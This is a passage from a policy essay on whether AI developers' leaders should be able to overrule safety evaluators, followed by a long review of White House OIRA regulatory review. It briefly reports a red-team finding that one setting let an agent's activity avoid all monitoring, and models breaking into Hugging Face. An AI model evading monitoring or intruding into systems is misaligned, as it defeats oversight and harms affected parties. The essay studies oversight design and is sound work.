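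Now suppose the chief executive disagrees with an objection. Whether this should lower the 30% depends on where the opinion came from. An executive who calls nine models in ten safe, whatever they are like, would clear 36 of the 40 dangerous models and about 86 of the 95 safe ones, which leaves the chance at 30%. Rereading the evaluators' report in a more hopeful mood adds nothing either. But if the executive has separate evidence and is as accurate as the reviewers, the calculation changes:

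new odds = old odds × (chance of clearing a dangerous model ÷ chance of clearing a safe one).

The old odds of danger are 40 to 95. Multiplying them by 20% ÷ 90% gives 8 to 85.5, so the chance of danger falls to about 9%.

| Safe models that reviewers object to | What leadership adds | Chance of danger after an objection | Release pays if the disaster costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No separate evidence | 30% | 3.4 times the cost of holding back |
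| 10% | Separate evidence, as accurate as the reviewers' | 9% | 11.7 times |
| 40% | No separate evidence | 10% | 10.5 times |
| 40% | Separate evidence, as accurate as the reviewers were at 10% | 2% | 44 times |

At Ferrier, the disaster would cost about 111 times as much as the delay, which is above every figure in the table. The evaluators put the chance of disaster at 2%, and the chief executive would need to show that it is below 0.9% to overrule them. To justify a figure of 0.5%, the executive would need evidence about four times as likely to turn up if the release is harmless as if it is harmful. Records of attackers moving within days to whichever model is easiest to misuse might be strong enough, but a hunch that they will move to the rival's model is not.

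No developer knows these rates precisely. Overrides provide some evidence about the reviewers' accuracy, but only if the company records each objection and what happened afterwards.

### Written reasons

Under this condition, Ferrier's chief executive would have to answer the evaluators' report in writing before going ahead, naming the evidence or benefit that outweighs each objection. A vague reason is harder to get away with on paper. If attackers then ignored the rival's model, the written answer would show that Ferrier had relied on a bad prediction. OIRA's disclosure rules and NASA's dissent procedure rest on a similar idea.

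GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company decided to proceed, and that no other leading developer does this in a structured way. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want developers to publish their reasons whenever they decline a recommendation from outside evaluators.

Leadership can evade the condition by writing that "the benefits outweigh the risks" every time. It can also persuade the reviewers to soften their report, so that there is no objection to answer. The company could prevent this by having reviewers send their report to the board and to leadership at the same time. Executives and reviewers may also put less in writing if they fear a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues warn that a court may compel disclosure of board minutes and incident reports once a company has shared them.

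### Notice to the board before release

Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023, now publishing as Jonas Freund) points out that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. He proposes an internal audit team that checks the company's risk management and reports directly to the board. When a chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, the head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that account.

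This team is the last of the "three lines" that Schuett (2022) adapted from banking and other industries in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. At Ferrier, the product team would manage the risks of what it builds, the evaluators would help and challenge the product team, and the auditors would check that both were doing their jobs. The auditors would find out whether the evaluators' report had reached the directors unchanged, and would not need to attack the filter themselves.

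Most large companies seem to use this arrangement. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% reported that their organisations followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence covered only internal audit. It included a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but perceived risk is a poor substitute for data on accidents avoided. Critics also say people in the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show them.

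*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that auditors could examine release decisions, escalation and the controls on overrides, among other things. Such audits are cheap compared with testing a model, and their findings stay valid for longer. However, good paperwork can hide a technical failure. The credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and its incident procedures, but it left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. Audits are also slow. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, at least as long as the delay Ferrier wanted to avoid. An audit could therefore reveal a pattern of bad overrides, but it would rarely settle a dispute before a launch.

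GovAI goes further than notice and suggests that Anthropic could require board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic already requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the danger the model adds to what already exists. Ferrier's chief executive made this kind of argument about the rival's launch, so Anthropic's rule would have required the directors' approval.

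The easiest way to evade a duty of notice is to send the papers the night before. A waiting period would prevent this. Ferrier's delay costs about $2 million a day, so giving directors ten days to read an objection would cost about $21 million. Staff also need to know whom to notify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 0% both for its escalation procedures and for having an executive risk officer, and found that the developer's framework referred only to "appropriate" governance bodies.

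### A second independent review

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes and give directors a view from outside the dispute. But the second review, like the chief executive's opinion, adds little unless it is based on separate evidence.

Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting let an agent's activity avoid all monitoring. Anthropic fixed another flaw within a day. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to find without knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an outsider who had read only the company's own report would probably have missed them.

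Dario Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators continuously, and Sam Altman has promised them employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators' findings to go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board. In exceptional cases, the evaluators could also report them to a government body, though developers may not agree to this while the assessments remain voluntary.

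A developer can weaken the review by limiting time or access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face, but could not query the model involved. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn at any stage for any reason.

A company can also ask the second reviewer the wrong question. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests hiring outsiders to check whether a developer follows its own framework. In the more demanding versions of these reviews, the developer would delay certain steps until it complied in key areas. Employees may tell such reviewers about problems they have kept from management. But Ferrier's override would pass this test, because its framework allows the chief executive to overrule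 the evaluators. Homewood and colleagues recognise that judging whether a framework is adequate is a different exercise.

### Publication

If Ferrier had to disclose that its evaluators wanted a delay, customers could decide whether to wait too. Legislators could see how often each developer overrules its reviewers. Ferrier would have good reason to hide how the 11 attacks worked, but not to hide that they had succeeded.

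Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make them look bad, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. Earlier arrangements let companies remove more. METR let participants in its *Frontier Risk Report* remove any non-public information about themselves, and it disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant. Some details that supported the report's main claims were removed without readers being told.

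One partial remedy is to let more people inside the company read everything. Anthropic withheld some material from its public report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, but showed the full text to its internal Stress-Testing Team and other technical staff, and planned to show it to some outside reviewers.

A publication rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would also miss the period when the company uses the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that companies' duties to disclose arise mainly when they release a system to outsiders. Ferrier could overrule its evaluators in March and let its own engineers use the model for months without having to publish anything until the launch.

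### Protection for the objector

The other conditions achieve little if reviewers are afraid to object. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers it examined had suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation had discouraged people in more than 40% of the cases. These figures come from people who did speak up, so they probably understate how many potential objectors stayed silent out of fear.

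*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a procedure modelled on how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US nuclear power plants, handles differing professional opinions. A panel of three people, ideally technical experts from outside the objector's chain of command, examines the disagreement. The objector may remain anonymous, have a surrogate speak for them, and appeal against the panel's decision. The procedure aims to resolve the dispute, whereas some government dissent channels only pass complaints upwards without requiring anyone to do much about them. The paper was written for a government project, but a developer could copy the procedure and put its internal auditors on the panel. Schuett similarly suggests that auditors act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, since auditors don't report to management.

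Anonymity would offer little protection at Ferrier, where only nine people evaluate the model. A manager can also punish objectors without dismissing them, by leaving them off the next project or passing them over for promotion six months later. The company could ask its auditors to track objectors' pay and posts for a couple of years.

A rule that protects only employees would leave out the hired attackers who got past Ferrier's filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that covering contractors could strengthen accountability but might require developers to add reporting channels.

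### A higher bar for irreversible harm

Ferrier can release its model to 300 vetted customers and cut them off if something goes wrong, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), it can never take them back. A company could let its chief executive overrule objections to the limited release but require two-thirds of the directors to approve publishing the weights.

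*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a similar division. A simple majority of the project's board could approve a new testing method, but a supermajority would have to approve using a newly trained model internally or ending a pause in training. Starting a pause would be much easier, but continuing it would require the agreement of increasingly senior people.

Leadership could avoid the higher bar for irreversible decisions by taking small steps. A release to 300 customers looks reversible, and so does each later expansion, until the model has 30 million users and withdrawing it would disrupt hospitals that rely on it. The bar should therefore depend on how large the release could become under the whole plan. Some harm, such as the theft of patient records, is also permanent even if the developer withdraws the model.

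### Facts and judgements of acceptable risk

Under the last condition, leadership may decide how much risk to accept but may not change the reviewers' findings. Kagan set much the same limit on presidents.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* draws on a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which separated risk assessment, the attempt to describe a danger accurately, from risk management, which involves value judgements about trade-offs. Mixing the two can distort how people see the danger. The council did not recommend separate staff for each task, because it worried that the two groups would stop talking to each other. The paper does recommend a separate team to estimate risks, although it concedes that worries about competitors can affect how much risk people tolerate without their noticing.

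In Ferrier's case, whether the model has crossed the capability threshold is nearly a question of fact, since the threshold is 20 practice networks and the model broke into 29. Real thresholds are usually vaguer. Under Anthropic's policy before February 2026, one threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", as GovAI quotes it. Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do this when most of the relevant tests had already become too easy for the model.

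Anthropic concluded that it could not. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* (2026) points to contrary evidence. In one experimental setup, the model made a task run 427 times faster, and the threshold was 100 times. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that the model could go on sale with its existing safeguards but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

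The speed-up of 427 times is a measurement, and no executive should be able to alter it. Whether a model that achieves this could also replace a junior researcher is a matter of interpretation, which specialists are better placed to judge. They may disagree with each other, though, and the 16 people surveyed worked for a company that stood to lose if the answer was yes. When the evidence is unclear, treating the model as over the threshold is a choice about acceptable risk, so leadership can properly make it, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

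A workable rule would let leadership release a model despite the reviewers' finding, but not replace that finding with its own. If the reviewers found that the model had crossed a threshold, the chief executive would have to write "the model has crossed the threshold and we are going ahead", which is much harder to defend in public than "the model has not crossed the threshold". That difficulty is the main protection the rule offers, and it is also why executives would prefer to dispute the finding.

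The problem has continued with later models. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that this conclusion rested mostly on testers finding the model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance too weak. Someone had to decide how good the model's advice would need to be to count as expert.

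Leadership can also accept the finding and move the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its threshold about junior researchers with one for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The change may have been a fair way to relieve the pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic to conclude that models were below the threshold. A developer could still make such changes less suspicious by applying each new threshold only to models it has not started testing.

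### Replies from both sides

People who want leadership to decide will object that seven conditions require so much paperwork that they in effect give reviewers a veto. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed the release by more weeks or months, though he argues that the delay could have benefited both the company and society. The burden also depends on how often reviewers raise false alarms. In the example above, accurate reviewers object to 135 of 1,000 models, while reviewers who often raise false alarms object to 420. A developer facing 420 objections would spend much of its time writing memos, or would stop trying to overrule its reviewers.

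Spreading a decision across executives, auditors and directors may also leave nobody responsible. Critics of the three lines model have said that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The chief executive's signature on the written reasons partly addresses this problem by showing who chose to go ahead. But if the directors must also approve, the chief executive can share the blame with them.

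Supporters of a veto object that a determined chief executive could meet every condition and still release a dangerous model. Some would give the decision to a different body. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes an oversight board with the final say on whether and how a developer uses its most capable models internally. The board could consist of outsiders or sit within a government agency. Developers disagree about such powers. OpenAI proposed the federal framework under which CAISI could not block a release. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, Anthropic published a proposal eight days later that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

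How far the conditions meet this complaint depends largely on what happens if the board doesn't respond. Suppose Ferrier's directors receive the objection on 2 May and have not replied by 12 May. If the launch then goes ahead, busy or timid directors will let most overrides through, and the evaluators will have little more than an advisory role with better records. If the launch has to wait for the directors to agree, the board can veto the override, and the final decision rests with neither the evaluators nor the person whose launch date they put at risk.

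## What OIRA review adds: coordination, analysis and delay

US agencies take more than 4,000 regulatory actions a year, on matters from the opening times of bridges to contaminants in drinking water. OIRA, the White House review office, examines the most important drafts. Under a written policy, an agency may generally publish if OIRA has not responded after 90 days, but in practice agencies keep waiting. By January 2008, for example, a rule to stop ships from hitting right whales had been at OIRA for 322 days.

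OIRA has only a few dozen staff, but they may know more than an agency's specialists about methods of analysis and what the rest of the government is doing. Supporters think the review coordinates agencies and improves their analysis, while critics think it mostly delays and weakens protective rules.

### How OIRA got its power

In *OIRA Past and Future*, Dudley (2019) traces White House review back to 1971, when Richard Nixon's officials began circulating draft rules on safety, consumer protection and the environment to other agencies. In practice they singled out the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, government economists openly criticised proposed rules during the public comment period, which could embarrass an agency but not stop it from publishing a rule.

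Congress created OIRA in 1980 to reduce paperwork. In February 1981, Ronald Reagan expanded its role by requiring agencies to send it nearly all their draft rules before publication and show that the benefits outweighed the costs. Agencies also had to respond to OIRA's comments before issuing a final rule, but nobody had to make those comments public. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (Copeland, 2010), Congress resisted by letting OIRA's funding authority lapse in 1983. It renewed that authority in 1986 only after making the office's head subject to Senate confirmation.

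Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's system in September 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs OIRA review. The order limited OIRA to reviewing "significant" rules, so the number of reviews fell from 2,000 to 3,000 a year to between 500 and about 700. It also required only that a rule's benefits "justify" its costs, a looser test than Reagan's that leaves more room for benefits nobody can price.

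### The procedure, step by step

Suppose EPA wants to limit a chemical that factories release into rivers. It expects the rule to cost industry $300 million a year and to prevent illness worth $700 million a year. (The rule and the figures are invented.)

EPA first sends OIRA a list of the rules it is planning and marks the ones it considers significant. A rule is significant if it may do any of the following:

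- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector, jobs, the environment or public health
- conflict with what another agency is doing or planning
- materially change the cost of benefits, grants or loans, or the rights of the people who receive them
- raise new legal or policy issues

The last category is loose enough to cover most rules a president cares about. If EPA has not marked the river rule as significant, OIRA has ten working days to disagree. OIRA can also waive its review.

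EPA then submits the draft, an explanation of why the country needs the rule, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. Because this rule costs more than $100 million, EPA must quantify these costs and benefits as far as it can. It must also analyse the reasonable alternatives and explain why its own plan is better.

An OIRA desk officer reads the package and consults the officials who handle EPA's budget at OMB, the White House budget office that includes OIRA. The review cannot end until they agree. OIRA may also send the draft to White House offices and to other departments, such as Energy or Transportation.

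OIRA has 90 days to finish a review, or 45 if it has reviewed the material before and nothing important has changed. The director of OMB can extend the review once, by up to 30 days. The agency's head can also request an extension, but the order doesn't say how long it may last. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, reads the order as allowing no more than 120 days in any case. But OIRA can avoid the limit by asking an agency to withdraw its rule and submit it again, which restarts the clock.

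If OIRA is satisfied, it clears the draft, with or without changes. Otherwise it can send the rule back for reconsideration with a *return letter*, which must cite the part of the order OIRA relies on. EPA's head can disagree in writing. Copeland stresses that OIRA has no formal power to approve or disapprove a rule and that the agency decides whether to publish. Under the order, however, agencies are not to publish a returned rule unless the law requires it. An agency head who still wants to publish can take the dispute to the President.

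Only the director of OMB, the head of the agency that wrote the rule, and the head of any other agency with a significant interest in it can start this escalation. The Vice President has 60 days to develop recommendations, and the President then decides or asks the Vice President to decide. George W. Bush gave the Vice President's role to his chief of staff in 2002. OIRA can therefore hold up a rule for as long as it has the President's support, but it has no independent veto.

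If the river rule clears this review, EPA publishes it as a proposal and normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment. OIRA then also reviews the final version. After publication, EPA must identify the substantive changes made since it submitted the draft and say which ones OIRA suggested. OIRA must release the documents it exchanged with EPA, keep a public log of its contacts with outsiders, and invite EPA to any meeting with them about the rule. In August 2026, for instance, the government's list of *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* showed when OIRA had received a proposal on fees for foreign students' work training and linked to any meetings about it.

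### Why OIRA rarely returns a rule

OIRA almost never issues return letters. The table gives the outcomes Copeland reports for selected years, as percentages of rules reviewed. A few per cent fell into other categories, such as emergency rules.

| Year | Cleared with changes | Cleared without changes | Withdrawn by the agency | Returned by OIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 37.3 | 53.4 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
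| 2000 | 60.4 | 34.3 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| 2001 | 45.6 | 28.1 | 22.0 | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 54.3 | 31.7 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| 2009 | 71.6 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 0.5 |

The peak in 2001 followed the arrival of a new administrator, John Graham. According to GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003), a study by Congress's auditing agency, OIRA returned 21 of the nearly 400 rules it reviewed in Graham's first eight months. That was more than in the previous seven years combined. In the next 15 months it returned 2 of more than 850.

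Graham probably still wanted to stop bad rules. He wanted agencies to bring difficult drafts to OIRA before formally submitting them, and warned that those who waited until the last minute were "rolling the dice". A few public returns made the warning believable. Once agencies had learned to consult OIRA informally, it could get its changes without writing a return letter.

Agencies also have reason to give way because OMB reviews their budget requests, and a fight over one rule could damage a relationship they need for funding. A withdrawal can also hide an objection, since nobody has to explain why the rule was withdrawn. But many withdrawals have nothing to do with OIRA's opinion of the rule. The high figures for 2001 and 2009 mostly reflect new presidents recalling rules their predecessors had left unfinished.

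OIRA can also delay a rule instead of returning it. A return letter is public and must give reasons, but OIRA can hold a rule under review without explaining why. When reviews became much longer in 2012, senior agency employees cited OIRA's reluctance to use return letters as one cause.

A return rate below 1% is consistent with OIRA being either very powerful or very weak. Copeland found that agencies seldom ignored OIRA's substantive suggestions. Some officials also said they left provisions out of their drafts because they expected OIRA to object, and counts of changes or returns don't include these omissions.

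### Review of independent agencies since 2025

Until 2025, OIRA did not review the rules of independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress had designed to be largely free of the president's direct control. President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the order covers at least 20 boards, commissions and other agencies. It excludes the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but includes its supervision of banks (Federal Register, 2025).

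The order's stated aim was to make regulators more accountable to the American people through the President they elected, which is close to Kagan's argument for Clinton's methods. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), the White House told the agencies how to comply. From 21 April, four days after the date of the guidance, they had to ask OIRA which of their actions were significant, according to Orrick's *OMB issues guidance for implementing executive order on agency accountability* (2025). On 22 May, OIRA finished reviewing an FCC proposal about the bodies that certify radio equipment. OIRA had last reviewed an FCC rule in 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

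The change could improve coordination, since several independent agencies regulate the same banks and markets as the Treasury. It also lets a president delay rules from agencies that Congress wanted to keep at a distance from the White House.

In October 2025, OMB shortened OIRA review to a maximum of 28 days for deregulatory actions and 14 days for action on "facially unlawful" rules, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. The National Law Review reported that OMB also presumed deregulatory actions were exempt from some of the usual consultation and analysis. The administration wants many of these actions. *The 7 biggest deregulation actions Trump has taken* (Klawans, 2026) described an instruction to pair each new regulatory change with ten deregulatory ones, and *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (Korte, 2026)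 reported 702 planned cuts that July.

If a second look catches mistakes in new rules, it should also catch them in repeals, though some of those repeals may be obviously right and need little study. Wrongly abolishing the river rule would cost the public $400 million a year, the same as wrongly failing to issue it.

### Whether review improves the rules

GAO made the most careful attempt to find out what OIRA review changes. OIRA completed 642 reviews between July 2001 and June 2002, and in 393 of them the agency changed or withdrew the rule or OIRA returned it. GAO selected 85 of those 393 rules, from nine health, safety and environmental agencies or offices with at least five such rules each. Its investigators then read the files and interviewed officials to work out who had asked for each change.

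They concluded that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of the 85 rules, or 29%. It had suggested significant changes to 17, returned 7 over their substance and asked an agency to withdraw one. In 22 of the 25 cases, its intervention seemed to affect the rule's costs or benefits, or the agency's estimates of them.

One of these cases is the kind of improvement OIRA's supporters hope for. When EPA was writing a rule to protect wildlife from power stations' cooling-water intakes, OIRA recommended letting each station choose measures suited to its site. EPA expected this to provide slightly smaller benefits at a much lower cost. In another case, EPA removed manganese from a list of hazardous substances at OIRA's suggestion, after steel manufacturers and a chemical company had lobbied OIRA. EPA had already rejected essentially the same argument from industry. GAO could not tell whether the lobbying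 had influenced OIRA.

The 29% figure overstates the share for all reviews because GAO left out the rules that passed unchanged. If the same share held for all 393 rules from which GAO drew its sample, OIRA would have significantly affected about 18% of the 642. This estimate is rough because OIRA may take a closer interest in health and environmental rules than in others. It also omits changes that OIRA obtained informally before agencies submitted their drafts, when OIRA considers itself most influential.

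Counting every rule that changed gives much higher figures. The Center for Progressive Reform found that OIRA changed up to 84% of health and safety rules, according to a 2014 study in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*. But OIRA's database does not distinguish a new pollution limit from a corrected spelling, or changes OIRA suggested from changes the agency made on its own. Of the 71 rules in GAO's sample that the database listed as changed, OIRA had suggested significant changes to only 17. For another 34, it had mainly asked for clearer explanations or for public comment on particular points. For the remaining 20, it had suggested minor edits or nothing at all. If the Center's rules followed the same pattern, OIRA would have significantly changed about 20% of them.

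The study in *Regulation* compared the estimated costs of 160 rules when agencies first proposed them with the estimates in the final versions, which came out in 2012 and 2013. Estimated costs rose for 74 rules, fell for 46 and stayed the same for 40. The average change was an increase of $137 million, though a few very large increases account for much of it. These results fit poorly with critics' view that OIRA routinely strips rules down to save industry money.

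The comparison is weak evidence about OIRA's effect, however. Public comments and new data also change a rule between proposal and publication, and OIRA did not review 49 of the 160 rules because they came from independent agencies. The comparison also misses anything OIRA changed before the agency published its proposal. Where OIRA did cause an increase, it may have made the rule stricter or only made the agency's calculations more accurate.

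Researchers at the Mercatus Center, which is generally sceptical of regulation, scored agencies' analysis of 108 economically significant rules from 2008 to 2012 on 12 criteria based on Clinton's order. The average score was 52%. The center's vice president for policy research cited this as evidence that OIRA had failed as a watchdog in testimony to Congress, *OIRA Alone Could Not Achieve President Carter's Goals*. The office was too small, with 45 staff in 2014 against 77 in 1981, and it did not review 92% of the rules that agencies had finalised over the previous decade.

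The scores show that poor analysis often gets past OIRA. We cannot tell from them how much OIRA's review improved the analysis, if at all, because Mercatus did not grade the drafts that agencies first submitted.

A 2000 study by Scott Farrow, described by Copeland, came closer to testing whether OIRA's reviews improve rules. Farrow used data from before Clinton's order and found that the reviews led to the rejection of some economically inefficient rules. But they did not seem to have made many of the others more cost-effective, for example by lowering the cost per life saved. OIRA may therefore have been better at stopping bad rules than at improving them.

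### What agencies and OIRA leave out of the files

In a better test, independent experts would grade drafts of each rule from before and after OIRA's review, without knowing which was which. The disclosure requirements in Clinton's order should make this possible, but agencies and OIRA have followed them unevenly. Where the requirements applied, GAO found that agencies had clearly identified the changes made since submission for only about 45% of the rules it examined, and the changes OIRA suggested for about 62%. The Federal Aviation Administration had no such records. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, kept its records out of the public file so that they would not become part of the official record in a lawsuit.

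OIRA also interprets its disclosure duties narrowly. It maintains that nobody has to disclose changes made during informal review, even though a formal review can last a single day after months of informal discussion. It also would not release exchanges between agencies and its desk officers, although most of the discussion happens at that level. OIRA feared that more disclosure would have a "chilling effect" on these conversations, but GAO saw no sign of this at the agencies that already disclosed informal changes.

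GAO made eight recommendations for greater openness, and OMB carried out one, a clearer log of meetings with outsiders. GAO looked again in 2009 and found that OIRA had prompted changes to 10 of the 12 rules GAO examined in detail. Agencies still disagreed about which changes they had to record and whom to credit for them.

### Delay

Delay is easier to measure than quality. OIRA reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, according to *Statement #18* (2013) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on government procedure. The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013) notes that the yearly average never exceeded 62 days in that period. It then rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013.

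Copeland, who did the research for ACUS, asked senior agency employees why. Several told him that officials had worried about issuing costly or controversial rules before the November 2012 election, as Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013) reported. Others pointed to slower consultation between agencies, and both employees and outside observers mentioned OIRA's shrinking staff. These explanations have different implications. Careful consultation may improve a rule, but waiting for an election adds nothing to its analysis. (Copeland was also a contact for GAO's 2003 study, so much of the best evidence on OIRA depends on one researcher's work.)

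Short staffing seems to explain part of the delay. Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) found that reviews took longer when OIRA had fewer staff and more work. ACUS recommended giving the office more staff or lending it some from the agencies, but the 2016 finding doesn't show that extra staff would also make reviews better.

The averages can mislead, because they count a review only when it ends. Suppose OIRA finishes nine reviews in 50 days each and clears a tenth that has been waiting for 500 days. Its average rises to 95 days, even though it was right to clear the old rule. Something like this happened in 2013. Between May and September, the number of unfinished reviews that had lasted more than a year fell from 51 to 27. But the Center for Progressive Reform argued in January 2014 that OIRA had merely found a new way to delay rules. Official review times do not include the informal stage,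 so OIRA could shorten them by moving work there.

Delay matters less if the review improves the rule. The river rule would provide net benefits of $400 million a year. If it lasts ten years, a 50-day review costs the public about $55 million, which OIRA can offset by raising the rule's yearly net benefits by 1.4%. A 140-day review would require a 3.8% improvement. OIRA's suggestion for the cooling-water rule might well have achieved either improvement. But the Center for Progressive Reform's *Weak Tea and Wide of the Mark* criticizes a delay of more than two and a half years for the proposed rule on silica dust, which damages workers' lungs. Delaying the river rule that long would cost the public $1 billion, and OIRA would have to make the rule 25% better to compensate. Moderate delay is therefore fairly easy to justify if the review improves rules at all, but nobody has shown that improvements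 large enough to justify the longest delays are common.

### Coordination and the charge of bias

Bagley and Revesz (2006), two law professors, disputed the main defence of OIRA review, which is that it coordinates agencies. They argued that OIRA does this much less than its supporters claim and that it is biased against regulation. OIRA examines rules that agencies want to issue but seldom asks why an agency has failed to issue one, so its review tends to leave the country with too few rules. Revesz later ran OIRA under President Biden.

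Some of the evidence supports the charge of bias. GAO found that OIRA's significant suggestions generally aimed to reduce burdens on industry, and that some would also reduce a rule's benefits. According to Dudley, critics in the 1980s had pointed out that costs are easier to see and count than benefits. For the river rule, factories can get price quotes for new equipment, while EPA has to estimate how many illnesses the rule will prevent. In 2001 OIRA asked the public which rules the government should change or abolish. The Mercatus Center made 44 of the 71 nominations, and 14 of the 23 that OIRA gave high priority.

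The best reply to the charge that OIRA is biased against regulation is that agencies lean the other way. *Evaluating Regulatory Reforms* (Abdukadirov 2014) describes the "tunnel vision" of agencies that pursue their own mission even when the money would do more good elsewhere. If EPA's staff care mainly about rivers, a reviewer who worries about costs may bring the final rule closer to what the public would want. OIRA has also sometimes pushed for more regulation. Under Graham it sent agencies public "prompt letters" suggesting new rules, though it later sent fewer. When it asked for nominations again in 2002, it invited proposals to extend rules, and more than a quarter of the suggestions called for stricter or new rules.

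This reply does not answer the complaint about coordination. Coordination is sound enough in principle. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a federal appeals court observed that single-mission agencies do not always have the answers to complex problems. OIRA does circulate drafts, and it returned some of the rules in GAO's sample partly because it thought agencies had not worked together. But nobody has counted the conflicts between agencies that the review prevented, or checked how many the agencies would have settled without it. The claim that OIRA is good at gathering other departments' knowledge still depends largely on the impressions of people who have worked there, such as Sunstein.

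As a remedy, Abdukadirov proposes a reviewer with scientific and economic expertise, a veto, and independence from the executive branch. OIRA lacks that independence because it works for the same president as most of the agencies whose rules it reviews. According to the Mercatus testimony, OIRA's administrators must judge whether they can win the political argument before they object to a rule. They are least likely to win when the president wants the rule, however poor its analysis.

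## What OIRA review does to agency expertise, and what carries over to AI developers

OIRA review can improve a rule and still damage the agency that wrote it. If White House officials rewrite scientific findings after the scientists have finished, outsiders have less reason to trust the findings, and the scientists may take less care over them.

### How OIRA changes the science

*A Place for Agency Expertise* (Wagner, 2015) examines what OIRA does to rules that depend on scientific research or computer models. It draws on congressional reports, other scholars' case studies and Wagner's own study of EPA's limits on pollutants in outdoor air. For these limits, EPA's scientists summarise the research, members of the public comment, and a committee of outside scientists reviews the work at every stage. OIRA often makes its changes after the committee has finished. While Sunstein ran OIRA, it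 generally had two scientists on its staff.

Wagner used the public record to identify OIRA's changes to the air pollution rules. OIRA typically made several dozen changes to a rule, most of them technical. In at least two rules, on nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide, EPA cut the number of air monitors it required by about 20% during the review. A smaller network is cheaper, but it gives EPA less evidence of whether a city is meeting the limit and can weaken the statistics behind the sampling.

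The clearest case is the 2008 ozone rule. EPA's staff and the outside committee had developed a separate standard to protect crops and other things besides human health. OIRA intervened at the last minute, and EPA adopted a different standard that the experts had rejected. Rogene Henderson, who had chaired the committee, told Congress that "willful ignorance triumphed over sound science". A federal appeals court later rejected the standard because EPA had not justified it adequately, but the court did not mention OIRA's role.

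Some of OIRA's edits change how an agency describes the evidence. In EPA's assessment of a group of flame retardants, OIRA's staff added that a sample was very small and allowed no firm conclusions. In a rule on mercury, OIRA recommended wording that played down the link to heart disease. Other edits change what companies must do. A food safety rule lost its requirement to monitor for pathogens. A rule on silica dust came out of review with a higher exposure threshold for workers' medical checks and less frequent checks.

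Some of these edits may have been right. Any careful referee might have made the remark about the small sample, and some of the changes may have come from scientists in other departments, whose comments OIRA passes on. Wagner objects that nobody outside the government could check whether the edits were right, because they came without reasons or evidence and after the outside scientists had finished their review. She acknowledges that it would take much more investigation to establish how much the changes mattered. For some rules, including one on lead, EPA kept no record of the changes.

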